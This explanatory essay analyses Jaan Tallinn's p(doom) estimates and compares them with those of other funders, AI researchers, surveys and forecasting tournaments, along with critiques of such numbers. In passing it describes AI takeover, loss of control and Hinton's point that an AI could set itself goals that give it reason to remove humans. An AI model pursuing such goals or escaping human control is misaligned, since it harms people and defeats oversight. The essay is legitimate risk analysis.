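Taken literally, 80 percent is the probability of catastrophe if Tallinn stops his work. He hasn't stopped, so his overall figure should be lower by however much he expects his future work to reduce the risk. If he thinks his work removes a tenth of the risk, the overall figure is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. The figure is about 79 percent if his work removes a hundredth of the risk, and 40 percent if it removes half.

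He gave no such fraction, but other remarks in the interview suggest that it is small. He doubted his influence over companies, and said that his institute's efforts to shape regulation had made little progress with the current US administration. He also said that people who work on AI safety can be much surer of having an effect than of having a good one. If his work did more harm than good, the overall figure would be above 80 percent. Presumably he thinks that it helps, since otherwise he would be doing something else.

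He may also have meant something looser. The interviewer had asked for his p(doom), and the dancing may just have been a vivid way to describe the world's present course. The literal version assumes only that Tallinn stops. Governments, companies and other campaigners could still slow AI down, and the 80 percent already allows for that chance. If he meant the present course, the 80 percent leaves out the chance of a slowdown, and his overall estimate would be lower. For example, if a slowdown had a one in four chance of happening and would cut the risk to 20 percent, his overall figure would be 65 percent.

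The literal reading fits his words better. The interviewer replied that the time and money Tallinn puts into the problem couldn't be trivial, and Tallinn agreed. On that reading, his overall figure is probably in the 70s, though he might well reject any number worked out this way.

He also didn't say what "doomed" means or when it would happen. He probably meant extinction, since he said in the same interview that his main concern was that "people will not live very long now", but he may have been including a permanent loss of control. He expects very powerful AI within years rather than decades, though he is less than 90 percent sure of any claim about timing. Doom could come well after the AI that causes it is built.

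### Has he become more pessimistic?

Tallinn's best-known estimates, 7 percent in 2023 and 80 percent in 2026, are compatible and don't necessarily mean that his p(doom) rose. The 7 percent was for a single generation, while the 80 percent has no time limit and covers every generation still to come. A total risk of 80 percent requires a risk of about 24 percent per generation over six generations, or about 42 percent over three. Both per-generation figures are within his 2023 range.

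Tallinn's other remarks from 2023 were at least as bleak as those from 2026. He compared humanity's situation to cancer with a bad prognosis but some hope of a cure. He was also "fairly confident" in predicting death without limits on large training experiments. Even if that meant 90 percent, the lower figure in 2026 would not show that he had become more optimistic either, because in 2023 he assumed that nobody restrained the companies, and in 2026 only that he himself stopped trying.

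Tallinn gave no estimate in the 2024 interview, but he called the experiments at the frontier "completely reckless" and said that he felt anxious. His host, Steve Hsu, suggested that human-level AI could be years away rather than decades, and Tallinn didn't object, so his talk of "years, not decades" in 2026 was not new. In 2024 he thought that AI still lacked long-term planning, but two years later he named no comparable missing ability and saw no sign that progress was stopping.

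The danger he describes has changed more than his confidence has. In 2023 and 2024 he talked mostly about a disaster during or soon after a training run. In 2026 he gave more attention to companies and economies that gradually stop needing people. A limit on training compute does less to prevent this, because companies could keep automating their work with the models they already have.

His plans have changed as well. In 2024 he was moving from funding safety research to what he called more direct action, such as supporting new laws and serving on a United Nations advisory body on AI. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement on superintelligence. Tallinn described it as a call for wide support from society and scientists before anyone rushes to build AI that people would probably lose control of. By 2026 he was trying to build public demand for rules, because politicians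 would find it easier to act if voters wanted them to.

He has also found more reasons for hope. In 2024 he was encouraged that politicians had begun to understand the problem after ChatGPT. He expected each new model to use up some of the time left but also to make people more determined to act. In April 2026 he was encouraged by the delay of Mythos and by Amodei and Hassabis both calling for some kind of slowdown at Davos in January. He hoped that if one company held back, the others would feel less pressure to race.

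By December, Tallinn could also point out that the Trump administration had blocked the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. He still told the BBC that no government understood what was coming, and warned that models could start improving themselves without people, according to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026).

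## How his figures compare with those of other funders and researchers

Tallinn's estimate of 80 percent is well above those of other well-known funders and above most researchers' estimates. But most of them were answering a different question, and many didn't specify a time period, as PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* points out.

Many of the quotations below come from ControlAI and from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both sources are meant to show that experts are worried, so their compilers had little reason to collect low estimates. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the work people do.

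| Person or group | Date | Event | Period | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | Apr 2023 | "Life ending disaster" | One tenfold increase in compute | Survival until then, no pause | 1–50%, midpoint 7% |
| Tallinn | Apr 2026 | "Doomed" (undefined) | Not stated | He stops working on AI risk | About 80% |
| Vitalik Buterin | Aug 2025 | p(doom) (undefined) | Not stated | Not stated | 12% |
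| Elon Musk | Mar 2025 | Robots annihilate humanity | 5–10 years | Not stated | 10–20% |
| FTX Future Fund | 2022 | Extinction or drastic loss of potential, through loss of control | Not stated | AGI by 2070 | 15% |
| Dustin Moskovitz | – | – | – | – | No number found |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Sep 2026 | Extinction | 10 years (from the question) | Not stated | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Evan Hubinger | Sep 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | No proper safeguards | Over 10% |
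| Dario Amodei | Sep 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated | 25% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | "Catastrophic" outcome | Not stated | Not stated | About 20% |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | Most humans die | 10 years after powerful AI | Powerful AI exists | 20% |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | Future irreversibly "messed up" | 10 years after powerful AI | Powerful AI exists | 46% |
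| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2023 | "AI doom" (undefined) | Not stated | Not stated | 70% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | – | – | – | – | No number found |
| Yann LeCun | 2026 | p(doom) (undefined) | Not stated | Not stated | Below nuclear holocaust |
| Summit on Existential Security | Feb 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | By 2100 | None | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years in one version | None | Medians 5–10% |
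| AI experts in a tournament | 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | None | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | None | Median 0.38% |

### Other funders

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said in August 2025 that he was "at 12% right now". ControlAI describes this as the probability of an extinction-level disaster, but Buterin doesn't specify an event or a period in the words it quotes. Elon Musk gave a more complete answer in March 2025. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him about killer robots annihilating humanity, he said 20 percent, maybe 10, within 5 to 10 years. Like Tallinn, Musk has money in a company that builds advanced AI.

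The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its probabilities in 2022 and offered prizes for arguments that would change them. It estimated a 15 percent chance that humanity would die out or lose most of its potential through loss of control of AGI, assuming that AGI arrived by 2070. The fund would have considered a change to 7 or 35 percent large. It closed when FTX collapsed that November.

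One entrant, Bates, argued for a much lower figure of about 1.6 percent in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. He argued that averages mislead when the uncertain steps in a calculation each range over several orders of magnitude, because a few very dangerous possibilities raise the average above the risk in most plausible worlds. But a funder deciding how much to spend should still use the average, since the dangerous worlds are where the money is needed.

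Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of the largest donors to AI safety, doesn't seem to have published a number. In February 2024 he said only that the risks were big and real enough for humanity to take them much more seriously. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz's funding, is on PauseAI's list, which runs from high to low. He appears between Kokotajlo, who has said 70 percent, and Stability AI founder Emad Mostaque, who has said 50 percent. His place on the list is too indirect to treat as his own statement.

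Buterin, Musk and the Future Fund all gave figures between 10 and 20 percent. Tallinn's condition can't explain the whole gap, because for his overall figure to be as low as 20 percent, he would have to believe that his own future work will remove three-quarters of the risk.

### Researchers and lab leaders

Hinton's public estimates are lower than what he has said he privately believes. In June 2024 he said he thought the existential risk was above 50 percent, but that he didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. When the BBC asked him in September 2026 about an Anthropic researcher's estimate of more than 10 percent within ten years, he called 10 percent "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, though 1 percent would be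 silly, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026). He was commenting on someone else's number, and if he also lowers his own figures to allow for his colleagues' views, his agreement with them is weak evidence that they are right.

Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, said in 2023 that he "got around, like, 20 percent" for a catastrophic outcome. In 2025 he compared the present course to Russian roulette but did not give a number.

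Amodei's 25 percent is at the top of the 10 to 25 percent range he gave in October 2023 for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Neither phrase necessarily means extinction. Tallinn told Manifold that many company leaders sincerely believe in the danger but also have a practical reason to acknowledge it. Their staff understand that AI could get out of control, he said, so a leader who dismisses the risk loses authority and finds it harder to hire. He thought the enormous sums Meta had paid for researchers were some evidence of this.

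Estimates can depend heavily on which event they cover. In 2023 Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, put 20 percent on most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46 percent on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within the same period. The 26-point difference is larger than the p(doom) of some people in the table.

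In September 2026 Tallinn saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", but gave no number. Semafor notes that he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. He also wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, meaning better ways to make AI pursue the goals people intend, he expects them to lose control permanently. He now seems to see the danger as closer, but he didn't say whether his estimate had risen from 46 percent.

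Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, said in 2023 that "AI doom is 70% likely", without defining doom or giving a date. In September 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that he expected the default course to end in AI takeover and human extinction. He gave 25 to 30 percent to a better future in which countries agree on limits and can check that others keep to them. People could also survive in some other, less attractive future, so the remaining 70 to 75 percent should not be read as his p(doom).

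The website for Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, denies that he puts the probability of doom at 99.999 percent, a figure Hinton once attributed to him, and calls it "an insane degree of confidence". People often treat Yudkowsky as certain of doom, but the book's title is a conditional claim about superintelligence. He could be almost sure of that claim and still think that people might decide not to build it.

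LeCun hasn't offered a percentage. Axios quotes him as saying that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", while PauseAI reports that he considers it less likely than an asteroid. A civilisation-ending asteroid is far less likely than a nuclear war, so PauseAI's comparison sets a much lower upper limit.

### What the surveys found

Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on risks to humanity's survival, the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers made public, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 percent.

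People who doubt the danger rarely make a career of preventing it, so this group was bound to give higher answers than AI researchers in general. Respondents who allowed publication may also differ from those who didn't. The question combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, and one respondent put extinction below 10 percent but thought disempowerment much more likely and wasn't sure it would be bad. The question also wasn't limited to AI, though AI probably accounts for most of the total.

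A larger survey in 2023 reached 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey asked about human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years, according to the encyclopedia article *P(doom)*. PauseAI reports medians of 5 to 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. Knowing how AI systems work doesn't make these researchers good at predicting what society will do with those systems. Researchers who were worried about AI may also have been more willing to reply.

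The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in late 2022 that compared AI experts with superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. The experts put the risk of a lesser AI catastrophe at 12 percent. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, and the organisers paid for successful persuasion, but few people changed their minds.

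The superforecasters had proved their skill on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and that skill may not carry over to a technology without precedent. The experts knew the technology better, but may have chosen their field because they already thought AI would change the world. Both groups answered before GPT-4 appeared, so their figures are weak evidence of what the same people would think in December 2026.

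### Where Tallinn falls

Tallinn's per-generation risk can be compared only with estimates that have a time limit, by spreading the total risk over the generations expected in that time. If three or four generations remain and all arrive within ten years, Hubinger's 10 percent comes to about 3 percent per generation, and Musk's range to between 3 and 7 percent. Both are within Tallinn's range of 1 to 50 percent, at or below its midpoint.

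The same conversion turns the summit's median of 25 percent into 7 to 9 percent per generation. If Tallinn still believed in 7 percent, his estimate would be about average for that group. The 2023 survey's medians, spread over the six generations he then expected, come to between 0.9 and 1.7 percent, close to his minimum. The figure is 0.5 percent for the tournament's AI experts and 0.06 percent for its superforecasters, so even his lowest estimate was higher than the typical estimate in either group. These conversions assume that all the risk comes with larger training runs, so they are upper limits for people whose estimates include other dangers.

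His 80 percent estimate is best compared with others that assume some effort fails or stops. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in July 2023 that without much international coordination, extinction would be "more likely than not". Tallinn sounds more pessimistic, because he assumed only that one person gives up, while Hendrycks assumed that the whole world fails to coordinate.

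Yudkowsky's claim and Christiano's September 2026 claim assume that someone builds superintelligence, while Tallinn's 80 percent allows for the chance that nobody does. A person who was 84 percent sure that someone would build superintelligence, and 95 percent sure that it would be fatal if built, would also arrive at 80 percent. Christiano's 2023 estimate of 46 percent was clearly lower than Tallinn's. It already assumed powerful AI, and dropping that assumption could only lower it, unless he expected most of the damage to come from something other than AI or after the ten years the estimate covered.

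The figures from Buterin, Bengio, Amodei and Kokotajlo correspond to the overall p(doom) that Tallinn declined to give, so they are not directly comparable with either of his statements. If the literal reading of his 2026 answer is right and his overall figure is in the 70s, he is close to Kokotajlo, who gave 70 percent, and far above the other three. Only 9 of the 59 summit respondents gave 70 percent or more. Even on the looser reading, with an overall figure of about 65 percent, he would be more pessimistic than three-quarters of them.

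### Are these probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore all such figures. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past events or by calculating from a trusted theory. Scientists can do some of both for asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Forecasters can do neither for AI catastrophe, so they rely on judgement, and their estimates vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, an AI expert at the 75th percentile gave a probability at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the 25th.

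A good track record wouldn't settle whom to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, even when the truth is one in a million. The second forecaster exaggerates rare dangers, but few events are that rare, and each mistake barely affects the score. Showing reliably which forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

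This is a problem for Tallinn's minimum of 1 percent per generation, because nobody could tell from his other predictions whether it should be far lower. It matters less for an estimate of 80 percent, because a record of ordinary forecasts shows whether someone says 80 when they should say 20, though accuracy on ordinary events might not carry over to AI catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because the subject attracts worried people and a high p(doom) can signal loyalty to the cause. They set aside possible underestimates because, they argue, people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof. They conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they reject limits on AI development.

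Hickman (2024) wrote *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a direct reply, while working at the forecasting site Metaculus. Hickman argues that giving numbers makes forecasters accountable for their predictions about AI, and that numbers complement scenarios and other qualitative methods. Accountability is a good reason to publish forecasts of AI's progress, but a weaker reason to publish forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be alive to score those that came true.

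A reader of the original essay gave a better reply, pointing out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that limits on AI are unnecessary or, as the essay also asserts, that they would probably increase the danger. A government that rejects every costly precaution is implicitly estimating that the risk is small.

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and colleagues, sorts the ways humanity could survive into four groups. AI might never become extremely powerful, people might ban it, its goals might be harmless, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Doom requires all four to fail. Someone who gives each a 50 percent chance of failing, assuming the earlier ones have failed, gets a p(doom) of about 6 percent. At 90 percent each, the result is about 66 percent, and reaching 80 percent requires almost 95 percent each. These inputs are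 still guesses, but listing them separately lets critics identify which one they think is wrong.

Another reader's objection applies directly to Tallinn's figures. A policymaker needs to know how much a measure would change the risk, but a single p(doom) already includes a guess about what people will do. If astronomers were sure of deflecting an asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but someone would still need to deflect it. A similar complaint appears on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, along with a preference for several probabilities, each assuming a different response. Tallinn's 2026 answer partly meets this objection because it states an assumption about what someone does. To be useful to a government, it would need a second figure for a world with, say, a treaty limiting AI training.

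Narayanan and Kapoor are right that probability estimates, including Tallinn's, have no authority of their own. Their argument justifies asking for reasons and ranges, but not acting as though the risk were negligible.

### How 10 percent sounded outside the laboratories

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. This happened in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on the 8th and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that has had more than 110 million views. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the odds above 10 percent within the next decade and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence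 under control.

Researchers had given such figures for years, but most people had never heard them. When Hinton endorsed 10 percent on the BBC's *Newsnight*, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, said "wow". Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post, published weeks before Anthropic's shares went on the market, as either a public relations disaster or an attempt to sell the shares through fear. Coxon denied that it was marketing. He said executives spoke carefully to the press and expressed more fear in private.

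Some coverage of Hubinger's estimate left out details. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported that Hubinger considered the current risks low and that the 10 percent applied without proper safeguards. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) omits both this condition and the ten-year time frame. 凤凰网科技 credited the figure to Coxon. Several outlets also reported Hinton's answer as support for Hubinger, although Hinton said in the same interview that nobody knew how to make such an estimate.

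The public still understood the main point. Someone who sincerely gives extinction a 10 percent chance, even out of ignorance, should be as worried as if they had calculated it. The researchers' calm is what needs explaining, and the book's website suggests that people in Silicon Valley exchange these numbers so casually that they forget what the numbers mean. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Outsiders were more likely to misjudge how firm the estimate was. A measured risk of 10 percent would change only with new data, whereas Hubinger could have said 5 or 20 percent without contradicting any evidence.

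The figures reached politicians anyway. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators on AI's dangers the following week, and Hinton addressed senators at the Capitol on 16 September. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports Hinton's explanation, which doesn't depend on any percentage, that even if nobody misuses an AI, it could set itself intermediate goals that give it a reason to remove humans.
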